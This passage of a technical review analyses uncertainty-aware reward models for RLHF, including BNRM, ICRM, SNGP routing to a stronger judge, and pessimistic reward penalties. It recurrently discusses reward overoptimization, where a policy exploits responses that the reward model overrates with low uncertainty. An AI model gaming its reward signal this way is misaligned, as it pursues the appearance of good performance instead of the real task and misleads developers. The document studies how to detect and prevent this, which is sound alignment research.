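All the active versions beat random pairs. In the smaller experiment, the best lead was 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points across runs. The lead was clearer in the larger experiment, but accuracy was highest when the rival's uncertainty had no influence. Cercola and colleagues attribute this to exploration helping less once the model has enough data. The posterior still affected the first pick, so uncertainty may have contributed, but comparing strong responses may be enough to explain the gain. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include an algorithm that picks strong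 responses by their ordinary scores.

Training also changed the last two layers of the network, about 6 million weights, while the posterior covered only the head. Each update therefore changed the features that the head takes as input, and the posterior could not represent uncertainty about those features. Cercola and colleagues did not measure calibration or the quality of a policy trained on the reward model.

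### Non-negative reward factors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces BNRM, which describes each response by 1,024 non-negative factors and gives each factor a non-negative weight that all responses share. The reward is the weighted sum of the factors. BNRM has one posterior over each response's factors, meant to capture ambiguity in people's preferences, and another over the shared weights, meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The priors favour values near zero, so if a factor measures something superficial, such as length, training can push its shared weight towards zero and remove its influence on every response.

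The exact posterior is intractable, so a network predicts the parameters of an approximate one from the text. Training maximizes the likelihood of the comparisons minus η times the KL divergence between the approximate posteriors and their priors. Duan and colleagues set η to 0.00001. If the likelihood is averaged over 40,000 comparisons, then under Bayes' rule the KL coefficient for the shared weights should be 1/40,000, or 0.000025, so η is the right order of magnitude for them. The coefficient for each response's factors should be 1. Because η is so much smaller, the prior barely constrains the factors' spread, and the network can shrink or enlarge it much as a variance head does.

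With 2 billion parameters and 40,000 training comparisons, BNRM reached 72.5 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 per cent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 65.2 per cent for an ensemble of three. The method added 1.3 per cent to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, a KL divergence of 5 nats, the ordinary model showed overoptimization, while the responses BNRM selected continued to score well under a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

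BNRM also reduced the bias toward longer responses, which ensembles fail to detect. In the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward there was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for BNRM. However, accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6 to 36.3 per cent, so BNRM still gave the worse response a higher reward most of the time.

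None of these results depends on the spread of the posterior, because the experiments don't penalize uncertain responses or measure calibration. The gain must therefore come from how the model is built and trained. The prior's strength seems to matter little. With η reduced tenfold, RewardBench accuracy was 72.7 per cent, slightly higher than before, although average accuracy over all the test sets was lower. The other possible causes are the non-negative factors, the random noise that training adds to them, the extra layer that computes them, and the learning rate, which was five times as high for BNRM as for the models it was compared with. Comparing BNRM with a Bradley–Terry model that has the same learning rate and an extra layer would show how much the Bayesian part contributes.

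Some of the factors are easy to interpret. GPT-5 labelled them from examples and described one as poor handling of safety. The strongest example of this factor was a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor has one of the larger shared weights, and because neither factors nor weights can be negative, it can only raise the reward of such a refusal.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than the reported gains suggest. Duan and colleagues trained two policies with BNRM and report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 75.0 per cent for one and from 55.7 to 62.3 per cent for the other. But the individual scores they give for the starting models average 67.5 and 62.1 per cent, which reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks, TriviaQA and RACE, account for nearly all of the larger gain. In a small human evaluation, two experts preferred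 the first policy's answers in 51 per cent of cases and the starting model's in 31 per cent. Because this comparison was with the starting model, it doesn't show that BNRM trains better policies than an ordinary reward model would.

### A posterior over one preference probability

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes the variational in-context reward model (ICRM), which has a posterior over a single number, the probability that A beats B in a given pair, and no distribution over weights. The model reads N example comparisons before it scores the pair, so a user can change the criteria it applies by changing the examples.

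ICRM outputs a utility and a confidence for each response. To compare responses A and B, it applies the logistic function to their difference in utility to get the mean μ of a Beta distribution, and adds their confidences to get its concentration τ. τ is like a number of imaginary votes, of which a share μ goes to A. The loss is lower when the observed choice has a higher probability, and it includes λ/N times the KL divergence from a uniform distribution.

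Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for a pair that A won has a unique minimum at

τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ)/(2 + N/λ).

With eight examples and λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues selected, this gives τ = 82 and μ = 0.988. Exact Bayesian updating on one win would give τ = 3 and μ = 0.667, so the loss gives a single label the weight of 80. The KL term in effect caps the predicted probability of a training label. This cap restrains the fit to the training pairs but does not limit the utility of a new response that a policy might find, although they present it as protection against overoptimization.

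The same algebra shows that τ measures little about the pair. If a share p of comparable pairs favours A, the best distribution has parameters 1 + pN/λ and 1 + (1 − p)N/λ, which add up to 2 + N/λ whatever the value of p. The ideal concentration therefore depends only on λ and the number of examples, and is the same for two café names that divide people as for two legal answers on which they agree. A trained network may not reach this ideal, but the loss does little to make τ a measure of familiarity.

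The researchers tested how well ICRM follows its examples by reversing the preferences in a fraction of them and counting how often the model chose the reversed preference on new pairs. They call the average gap between the two fractions a calibration error. It was 0.076 when the model was given 64 examples about safety and tested on moral dilemmas, lower than for a language model acting as judge. This differs from calibration in the usual sense. If 30 per cent of the labels favour the reversed standard, a calibrated model could give that standard a 30 per cent chance on every pair. It would then always choose the more likely original preference, so its error on this measure would be 0.3.

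An ablation on a safety dataset separates the effect of the Beta distribution from that of the KL term. The table shows the error on the same measure for different numbers of examples.

| Training objective | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with examples | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Beta distribution, no KL term | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta distribution, fixed KL weight | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
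| Beta distribution, KL weight λ/N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The Beta distribution alone made almost no difference. The improvement came from the regularization provided by the KL term, and Hong and colleagues draw the same conclusion. ICRM's accuracy also depended heavily on the examples. It scored 60.5 per cent on RM-Bench with one example and 70.8 per cent with 64, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2 per cent with none.

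Only one experiment used the confidence output directly. It trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and the reward was the utility multiplied by the confidence. The policy solved 53.8 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 51.4 per cent for a policy trained on a Bradley–Terry model and 50.4 per cent for one trained by checking answers. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and a second version of ICRM, with λ = 0.5, solved only 50.2 per cent. Hong and colleagues call the product a heuristic. Adding the same constant to both utilities leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but it can change which response gets the higher reward. For example, utilities of −1 and −2 with confidences of 3 and 1 give rewards of −3 and −2, so the second response ranks higher. If 5 is added to both utilities, the rewards become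 12 and 3, and the first response ranks higher.

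## A Gaussian-process output layer that sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

In a linear head, the variance grows with the length of the feature vector, so it can be small for an unfamiliar response and large for a familiar one. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance is meant to depend on distance from the training data. They use the uncertainty to route comparisons, not to lower rewards. A preference model with 8 billion parameters makes most of the comparisons, and a stronger, slower language model makes the uncertain ones.

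The stronger judge is DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before giving a verdict. On the hard part of RM-Bench, it picks the better response 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. But DeepSeek-R1 often writes more than a thousand tokens per verdict, so it is too slow to judge every comparison during reinforcement learning.

### From two responses to one uncertainty

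The preference model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, takes the prompt and both responses as one text. Its internal state at the last token is a vector h of 4,096 numbers, and its output g(h) estimates the first response's reward minus the second's. Such models can favour a response because of its position, so Xu and colleagues train on every pair in both orders and average the two predictions at test time. Houlsby and colleagues' preference kernel guaranteed that swapping the responses would reverse the prediction, but this network has to learn that property.

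The output layer is a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) describe for classifiers in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. They prove that if a classifier has no information about an input, giving every class the same probability minimizes the worst-case loss. To apply this rule, the classifier needs to measure how far an input is from the training data. Ordinary networks can lose information about this distance by mapping very different inputs to almost the same vector, which is called feature collapse.

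Spectral normalization is meant to prevent the collapse. Modern language models consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Suppose that when two inputs are a distance d apart, their corrections differ by at most αd. The outputs are then between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. With α = 0.1, twelve such blocks multiply the original distance by a factor between 0.28 and 3.1. To keep α small, spectral normalization estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch any vector, and shrinks the matrix if that factor exceeds a chosen bound.

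Xu and colleagues normalize only the last decoder layer and set its bound α to 1. The minimum distance (1 − α)d is then zero, so the theorem does not rule out collapse in that layer. The earlier layers have no bound. The missing guarantee may matter less in practice than in theory, because *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found that the strength of such regularization correlates only weakly with calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

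The vector h then passes through D = 4,096 random cosine features:

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b).

The entries of W are random draws from a standard normal distribution, those of b are random angles between 0 and 2π, and training doesn't change either. For two inputs a distance d apart, φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximates the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2). This is because, for a single feature with weights w, the product of the two cosines averages to half of cos(w·(h − h′)) over the random angle. Since w·(h − h′) is normal with mean zero and standard deviation d, its cosine averages exp(−d²/2). With 4,096 features, the approximation is typically off by about 0.016 for distant inputs, whose true kernel value is close to zero.

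The output is φ(h)ᵀβ, which is linear in the trained weights β, so the Laplace approximation works as it does for a linear head. After two training epochs, Xu and colleagues freeze the network and make one more pass over the data to compute the covariance matrix Σ. Its inverse is

Σ⁻¹ = τI + (sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the training comparisons),

where p is the predicted preference and τ = 0.001 is the prior precision. For a new comparison, the variance of g is φᵀΣφ, and the uncertainty is

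u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), with λ = 10.

The model's final estimate of the reward difference is g/u. If g = 2, a variance of 0.05 gives u = 1.22 and a predicted preference of 84 per cent, while a variance of 0.10 gives u = 1.41 and 80 per cent. Without the division, the prediction would be 88 per cent. Liu and colleagues give the usual value of λ as π/8, or 0.39, which would give u = 1.02 at a variance of 0.10. The model's larger λ spreads the uncertainties out but doesn't change their order, so u is better suited to ranking comparisons by uncertainty than to measuring error.

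SNGP needs only one model and one pass per input, and here it lowered accuracy only slightly. After training on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, the model scored 87.3 per cent on RewardBench and 68.0 per cent on RM-Bench, compared with 87.7 and 68.7 per cent for the same model with a linear head.

### Familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

Average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on HelpSteer2-Preference, even among pairs with similar predicted reward differences. The HelpSteer2-Preference data included 352 validation pairs that the model had not trained on, so having seen the training examples doesn't fully explain the gap. This is better evidence that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data than Lou and colleagues' multiplication problems, which they compared only with training examples.

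But almost none of the benchmark pairs were far from the training data by the model's own measure. The average uncertainties were between about 1.2 and 1.4, and only 2 per cent of the pairs in either benchmark exceeded 1.45, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11. With τ = 0.001, an input unrelated to every training pair would have a variance of about 1,000 and an uncertainty of about 100. Some implementations of SNGP rescale the prior variance to 1, which would lower the maximum uncertainty to 3.3. Even then, the training data would have removed about nine-tenths of the prior variance for nearly every pair.

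The finite number of features may be part of the reason. A Gaussian process with an exact Gaussian kernel keeps its full variance far from the data, however many comparisons it is trained on. Here, 13,532 training inputs, counting each comparison in both orders, are used to fit only 4,096 weights, so few directions in weight space can remain unconstrained.

Earlier tests of SNGP also give reasons for caution. Liu and colleagues found that it was better calibrated than other single-model methods and better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) cites benchmarks in which methods of this kind were considerably less well calibrated than ensembles.

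### What a correlation of −0.2 can support

Xu and colleagues report a rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. With thousands of pairs, chance is not a plausible explanation. The correlations are also stronger than they look, because each prediction is either right or wrong, which limits how strong a correlation can be. Even if every error had higher uncertainty than every correct prediction, the correlation would reach only about −0.58 on RewardBench and −0.81 on RM-Bench.

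The two correlations are easier to interpret as the chance that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a random correct one. They correspond to chances of about 68 and 64 per cent, where 50 per cent would be no better than guessing. If the uncertainties of right and wrong predictions on RewardBench followed normal distributions of equal width, the most uncertain tenth of the pairs would contain about 23 per cent of the errors, but the model would have predicted about 70 per cent of the pairs in that tenth correctly.

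A signal like this can help allocate a limited budget. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the benefit for a signal of similar strength. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt and gave a confidence interval for each score. Interval width correlated at 0.26 with the improvement from consulting a better reference. When the budget allowed a quarter of the prompts to be checked, choosing those with the widest intervals achieved 26 per cent of the possible gain over choosing at random.

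Similar uncertainty estimates can also filter data. In an image reward model from *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026), a randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one 69 per cent of the time. Keeping only the lowest-variance half of the pairs raised accuracy from 79.4 to 90.1 per cent, though the test used training pairs.

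The uncertainty estimate fails to flag most errors, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that a comparison is reliable. During optimization, a policy needs to find only one kind of response that the reward model overrates with low uncertainty to exploit it.

### Routing compared with random choice

Xu and colleagues sent every pair whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1 and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy averaged over each benchmark's categories.

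| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 58 (1.9%) | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 274 (9.2%) | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 719 (24.1%) | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 1,270 (42.5%) | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 242 (2.0%) | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 1,285 (10.7%) | 71.6% | 70.0% |
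| | 3,188 (26.7%) | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 5,270 (44.1%) | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Routing by uncertainty did better at every budget. On RewardBench, 42.5 per cent of the calls to the judge were enough to get 86 per cent of the total improvement from using it. In the chat category, routing reached 98.3 per cent accuracy, higher than the preference model (95.8) or the judge (95.5) alone, so the two models made different mistakes.

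Choosing pairs by uncertainty has a smaller advantage over choosing them at random when running time is equal, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1 per cent of pairs to the judge took 540 seconds and gave 90.6 per cent accuracy, while sending a random 42.5 per cent took 541 seconds and gave 89.1 per cent. The lead was 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 points at an equal number of calls.

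On RM-Bench, much of the advantage of routing by uncertainty could come from recognizing the subject of a prompt. The benchmark has 529 prompts about mathematics, 441 about safety, 228 about code and 129 from general chat. On safety, the preference model scored 91.2 per cent and the judge 92.0, so calling the judge adds little. The judge was 10 points better on chat, 34 on code and 36 on mathematics. At the largest budget, routing by uncertainty captured 63 per cent of the judge's advantage on chat, 72 per cent on code and 66 per cent on mathematics. A router that skipped every safety prompt and chose at random among the rest would need to send 44.9 per cent of all pairs to the judge for the same gains, compared with the 44.1 per cent that the uncertainty router sent. The two percentages are just as close at the three smaller budgets.

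The rank correlation has the same weakness. If uncertainty were always lower for safety prompts but otherwise random, its correlation with accuracy on RM-Bench would be about −0.27, stronger than the observed −0.23. The uncertainty probably carries some information within a subject, because safety accuracy rose to 92.7 per cent, higher than either model's accuracy alone. Comparing the router with random selection within each subject would show how much information it carries. Xu and colleagues also don't compare their router with the simplest alternative, which is to send the stronger judge the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50 per cent.

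### Training a policy with the router

For reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues used RLOO, an algorithm that draws K responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Only reward differences matter, so the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (sum of p(i, j) over the other responses j) / (K − 1),

where p(i, j) is the estimated reward of i minus that of j. If u exceeds the threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the estimate, counting as 2 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss. Suppose the preference model puts a response 1 point ahead of one rival and 0.5 ahead of another, and the judge prefers it to a third. Its advantage is (1 + 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1.17.

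The policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained on 19,456 prompts with four responses each. The table shows its win rates on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judged its answers against those of an older GPT-4 model, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge. The AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for length.

| Training | Comparisons sent | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
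|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5% | 22.31% |
| Preference model only | 0 | 28.1% | 25.40% |
| Uncertain pairs to the judge | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% |
| | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| Random pairs to the judge | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% |
| | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing in all six comparisons in the table, although on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, it trailed slightly at the smallest budget. The differences are small. The largest gain from routing over the preference model alone is 1.7 points, and the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard are about ±2 points. Two of the three policies with random routing also did worse on Arena-Hard than the policy with no judge. Better feedback should not make a policy worse, so differences of this size may be noise between training runs.

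At a threshold of 1.30, the router flagged 42.5 per cent of the pairs in RewardBench and 44.1 per cent in RM-Bench, but only 9.0 per cent of the comparisons between the policy's own responses. The policy may have stayed close to familiar text during its single epoch, or the uncertainty estimates may have been too low for some of its unfamiliar responses. The experiment doesn't track a gold reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, so it can't distinguish these explanations or test whether routing prevents overoptimization.

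### Whether a single score can have an uncertainty

Xu and colleagues compare responses in pairs partly because they consider uncertainty ill-defined for a model that scores each response alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every response's score changes no prediction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in a proposition. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choice as scores of 2 and 1, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. If one ensemble member gives the first pair of scores and another gives the second, each response's score has a standard deviation of 1.5, even though the members agree completely about the comparison. Xu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to choose a prior for such a model or interpret its variance.

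One reply is that a prior fixes the constant. In a Bayesian model, a quantity that the data don't determine keeps its prior distribution, as in Chu and Ghahramani's exact Gaussian process. Suppose each reward is the sum of a level shared by all responses to the prompt, with prior variance a, and an individual part, with prior variance b. If comparisons reveal every gap among k responses exactly, the variance of each reward is still

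a + b/k.

With a = 0.607, b = 0.393 and k = 2, this is 0.80, the same limit that a million comparisons could not lower in the example of items 0 and 1. The uncertainty is therefore well defined, but the practical objection still holds because a router that used this variance would call the judge on prompts whose best response was already clear.

Training can also centre the rewards around zero, as the ensembles in *RewardUQ* do. The scores 5 and 4 then become 0.5 and −0.5, and so do 2 and 1, which removes the false disagreement. This works for the training prompts, but on an unfamiliar prompt the ensemble members' scores may again be centred on different levels, and the variance of a single score would include that difference.

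The variance of the difference between two rewards avoids the problem because s(x) cancels. Chu and Ghahramani's model already uses this variance in its predictions. In the ensemble example, both members give a difference of 1, so the variance is zero. A linear head provides the variance of the difference directly, and an ensemble needs only to subtract each member's two scores before measuring the spread.

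The additive constant is a good reason not to route by the variance of single scores, but it isn't a reason to read the responses together. A router could instead use the variance of the differences between single scores, since RLOO uses only differences. Reading the responses together might still help a model detect that one contradicts the other, and it lets the model represent preferences that no set of single scores could produce. Xu and colleagues don't compare their router with one that uses the variance of differences between single scores, so the benefit of the pairwise design remains unmeasured.

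The shared level can be large. In Landesberg's main test, which used 5,000 prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in GPT-5's scores. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Low uncertainty about single scores could likewise come from predicting which prompts are easy rather than which response is better.

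### What comparing in pairs costs

Scoring K responses takes K passes with a model that reads them one at a time, and K(K − 1) with a pairwise model that reads every pair in both orders. The pairwise model therefore needs 12 passes for 4 responses, 56 for 8, and 240 for 16. Each pairwise pass is also longer, because it includes both responses. With a prompt of 200 tokens and four responses of 500 tokens each, single scoring processes 2,800 tokens and pairwise scoring 14,400. Comparing every pair among the 12,500 responses that Yang and colleagues used in best-of-n sampling would take 156 million passes.

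Calling the judge, DeepSeek-R1, adds more time. A batch in the policy experiment had 256 prompts and 1,536 distinct pairs, of which about 92 to 276 went to the judge. The service accepted 200 requests a minute, so most of these could run in parallel. Sending all 1,536 pairs would have taken nearly eight minutes per batch.

Pairwise predictions can also be intransitive, because the model makes each one separately and they need not fit a single ranking. Suppose it puts A ahead of B by 2, B ahead of C by 2, and C ahead of A by 1. Averaging each response's margins gives advantages of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C, so C ranks last although the model prefers it to A. If all three margins were equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Averaging always produces a ranking, but it discards the contradictory part of the predictions. The judge's fixed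 values of 2 and −2 could create further contradictions, since they don't reflect how much better a response is.

In Landesberg's experiments, which used prompted judges rather than trained preference models, the benefit of pairwise judging depended on the setting. When GPT-5 chose between two responses, comparing them directly achieved 61.2 per cent of the possible gain over random choice, against 21.1 per cent for scoring them separately, which often produced ties. In a 40-prompt pilot with four responses, separate scoring achieved 79.8 per cent of the possible gain, against 68.6 per cent for a full set of comparisons, which used about twice as many tokens.

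### Routers and abstaining judges in 2026

Later reward models build the stronger judge into the same network. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that first answers with a single token and writes out its reasoning only if two measures of confidence are low. One is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and the other detects probability leaking to irrelevant tokens. With 8 billion parameters and no external judge, the model scored 92.0 per cent on RewardBench and 87.9 on RM-Bench, compared with 91.6 and 81.9 for Xu and colleagues' router at its best setting. Compared with reasoning about every pair, it used 22.5 per cent fewer tokens and lost almost no accuracy.

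The comparison doesn't show which uncertainty signal is better, because Wu and colleagues started from Qwen3, a newer model, and trained on about three times as many pairs. Even without reasoning, their model scored 80.3 per cent on RM-Bench, 12 points above Xu and colleagues' preference model.

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler signal, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Its 14-billion-parameter model reconsiders its answer unless this difference is at least 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.3 per cent for the chosen answer. On RM-Bench, the model scored 74.8 per cent without reconsidering, 84.2 per cent when it always reconsidered and 81.9 per cent with the threshold. The threshold version thus kept about three-quarters of the gain without a Gaussian process or a covariance matrix.

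The margin between two answers can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so routing by it would send the café names to the judge along with the tenancy answers. For this reason, Xu and colleagues route by u instead. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that avoids expensive calls on inherently ambiguous queries. Margins can also fail because scores are tied. In Landesberg's data, the top score was tied in 99 per cent of prompts, so routing by the margin was barely better than chance.

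Landesberg also shows that a router should target the expected gain from a call, which is the probability that the first model is wrong multiplied by the severity of the error. An uncertain choice between two nearly equal responses isn't worth a call, even if the model has never seen anything like them. Neither u nor the margin accounts for severity.

Other systems choose the threshold to limit the error rate. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) passes a comparison through a series of language-model judges, each of which answers only if its confidence is high enough. It sets the thresholds on labelled examples to guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search, which an uncertain judge uses to find evidence and try again before abstaining. That could help with the tenancy question, where the missing knowledge is public.

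Such guarantees normally require new cases to resemble the labelled examples used to set the threshold. A policy's responses change during training, so a threshold that was safe at the start can become unsafe. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to collect new labels as the policy changes, including for low-uncertainty comparisons, because those are never sent to the judge.

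## Lowering the reward where the model is uncertain

A developer who has no stronger judge for a router to call can still act on uncertainty by lowering the rewards of responses the reward model is uncertain about before the policy trains on them. This is called pessimism. Two forms have already appeared: taking the minimum reward over an ensemble and penalizing variance. Hahami and colleagues derive both from one formula, which also sets the size of the penalty. Their paper is purely theoretical, and experiments with pessimism have had mixed results.

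### An adversary who pays to change the reward

Suppose the reward model gives a response a distribution p of possible rewards. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but must pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) ].

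To find it, write C for the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution with density p(r)·e^(−r/β)/C, which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting Q* into the definition of KL divergence shows that the total for any Q equals

β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

Only the first term depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals Q*. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and

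effective reward = −β log C = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

The effective reward can't exceed the mean μ, because the adversary can always leave p unchanged and incur no penalty. A smaller β reduces the penalty for changing p, which makes the effective reward more pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues set β to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so the reward becomes more pessimistic as that penalty weakens and the policy can exploit reward errors more easily. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal.

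### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

As β grows without limit, the adversary can't afford any change, and the effective reward becomes the mean. As β shrinks to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum over its members. The minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it can reduce performance, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes. Between these limits, the effective reward expands into

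μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where σ² is the variance of the reward and κ₃ its third central moment, which is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low rewards. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

Coste and colleagues' variance penalty has this form, with a coefficient λ that they chose by trial and error and that corresponds to 1/(2β) here. One of the two penalties that Yang and colleagues tried with Laplace-LoRA also has this form. Their other penalty, a multiple of the standard deviation, corresponds to an adversary with a fixed limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty proportional to it. Lowering the mean of a normal distribution by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²) nats from the original, so an adversary limited to ε nats can lower the mean by at most σ√(2ε).

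Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The scores have a mean of 1.4 and a sample variance of 1.6.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% | −0.60 | −1.80 |

At β = 1, this response would rank below one that all ten models scored at 1, despite having a higher mean. At β = 4, it would rank above that response. The normal approximation gives a slightly high score at β = 1 because it ignores the long lower tail. For β below one-third, the approximation falls below −1, the lowest of the ten scores, which no reweighting of those scores could do.

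This failure can matter in practice. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in their reinforcement-learning runs, for which the formula gives λ = 50. With that coefficient, the exact effective reward in the example would be −0.98, but the normal approximation would give −78.6. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a few members give little information about the tails. The exact formula gives too high a value on average when applied to a small sample, and this bias grows with σ/β. The normal approximation is therefore safest when the spread of the scores is small compared with β.

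### When averaging raises uncertain rewards

Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite result, from a Bayesian argument. It treats policy training as inference about an event called optimality, which has probability e^(r/β) when the reward is r, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible one is zero. If r is uncertain, one averages this probability over p. Bayes' rule, with the original policy as the prior, then multiplies each response's probability by E[e^(r/β)]. That is the same as using the effective reward

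β log E[e^(r/β)],

which is never below the mean. For a normal distribution it is μ + σ²/(2β), so if two responses have the same mean, the more uncertain one becomes more probable.

The two results differ in how they average the factor e^(r/β) by which a policy multiplies a response's probability. At β = 1, the eight high scores in the example give a factor of 7.39 and the two low ones a factor of 0.37. The arithmetic mean of the ten factors is 5.99, which corresponds to an effective reward of 1.79 (the optimistic formula). The geometric mean is 4.06, which corresponds to 1.4 (the mean reward), and the harmonic mean is 1.53, which corresponds to 0.43 (the pessimistic formula).

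Optimism and pessimism differ in whether the true reward is assumed to come from p as stated or from a distribution that an adversary has altered. But trusting p isn't enough to produce optimism. A developer who trusts p and maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty needs only the mean reward, because the objective is linear in the reward. The increase above the mean comes from using a probability of optimality that is exponential in the reward, which gives a chance of a very high reward more weight than an equal chance of a very low one.

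The argument for lowering the reward where the model is uncertain depends on distrust of the posterior. Aouad and colleagues proved that using the mean of an exact posterior as the reward already prevents overoptimization on average. A further penalty can then only lower the expected value of the objective. If the posterior is approximate, a penalty may protect against the approximation's errors, but its size is computed from the same unreliable posterior.

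### What a stronger KL penalty cannot do

Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty as a safeguard as of 2026, and that many other regularization techniques have appeared and then disappeared from the next generation of models. Pessimism has to work better than simply increasing β, the weight on the KL penalty.

When two responses are equally likely under the original policy, a stronger KL penalty can only weaken a preference for the unfamiliar one, while pessimism can in principle reverse it. Suppose the familiar response has an estimated reward of 2 and a variance of 0.25, and the unfamiliar one has an estimated reward of 3 and a variance of 4. At β = 1, ordinary training makes the unfamiliar response 2.7 times as probable as the familiar one. Strengthening the KL penalty to β = 2 reduces this ratio to 1.6, and raising β further brings it closer to 1 but never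 below. With pessimism at β = 1, the effective rewards are 1.88 for the familiar response and 1.00 for the unfamiliar one, and the ratio falls to 0.42.

If both responses had the same variance, the penalty would cancel out. The benefit therefore depends on how well the variance separates overrated responses from others to the same prompt.

### Weighting the KL penalty by variance

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, put the uncertainty into the KL penalty. They multiply each response's contribution to the divergence by the variance of its reward, so the policy pays more for raising the probability of an uncertain response. They state that the best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(r/(βσ²)) and rescales. This can't be exactly right, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the problem unchanged but changes the formula. Solving the problem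 directly gives

new probability = original probability × exp( (r − ν)/(βσ²) − 1 ),

where ν is a threshold for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As a response's variance grows, its probability approaches 1/e, or 37 per cent, of the original value, whether its reward is high or low.

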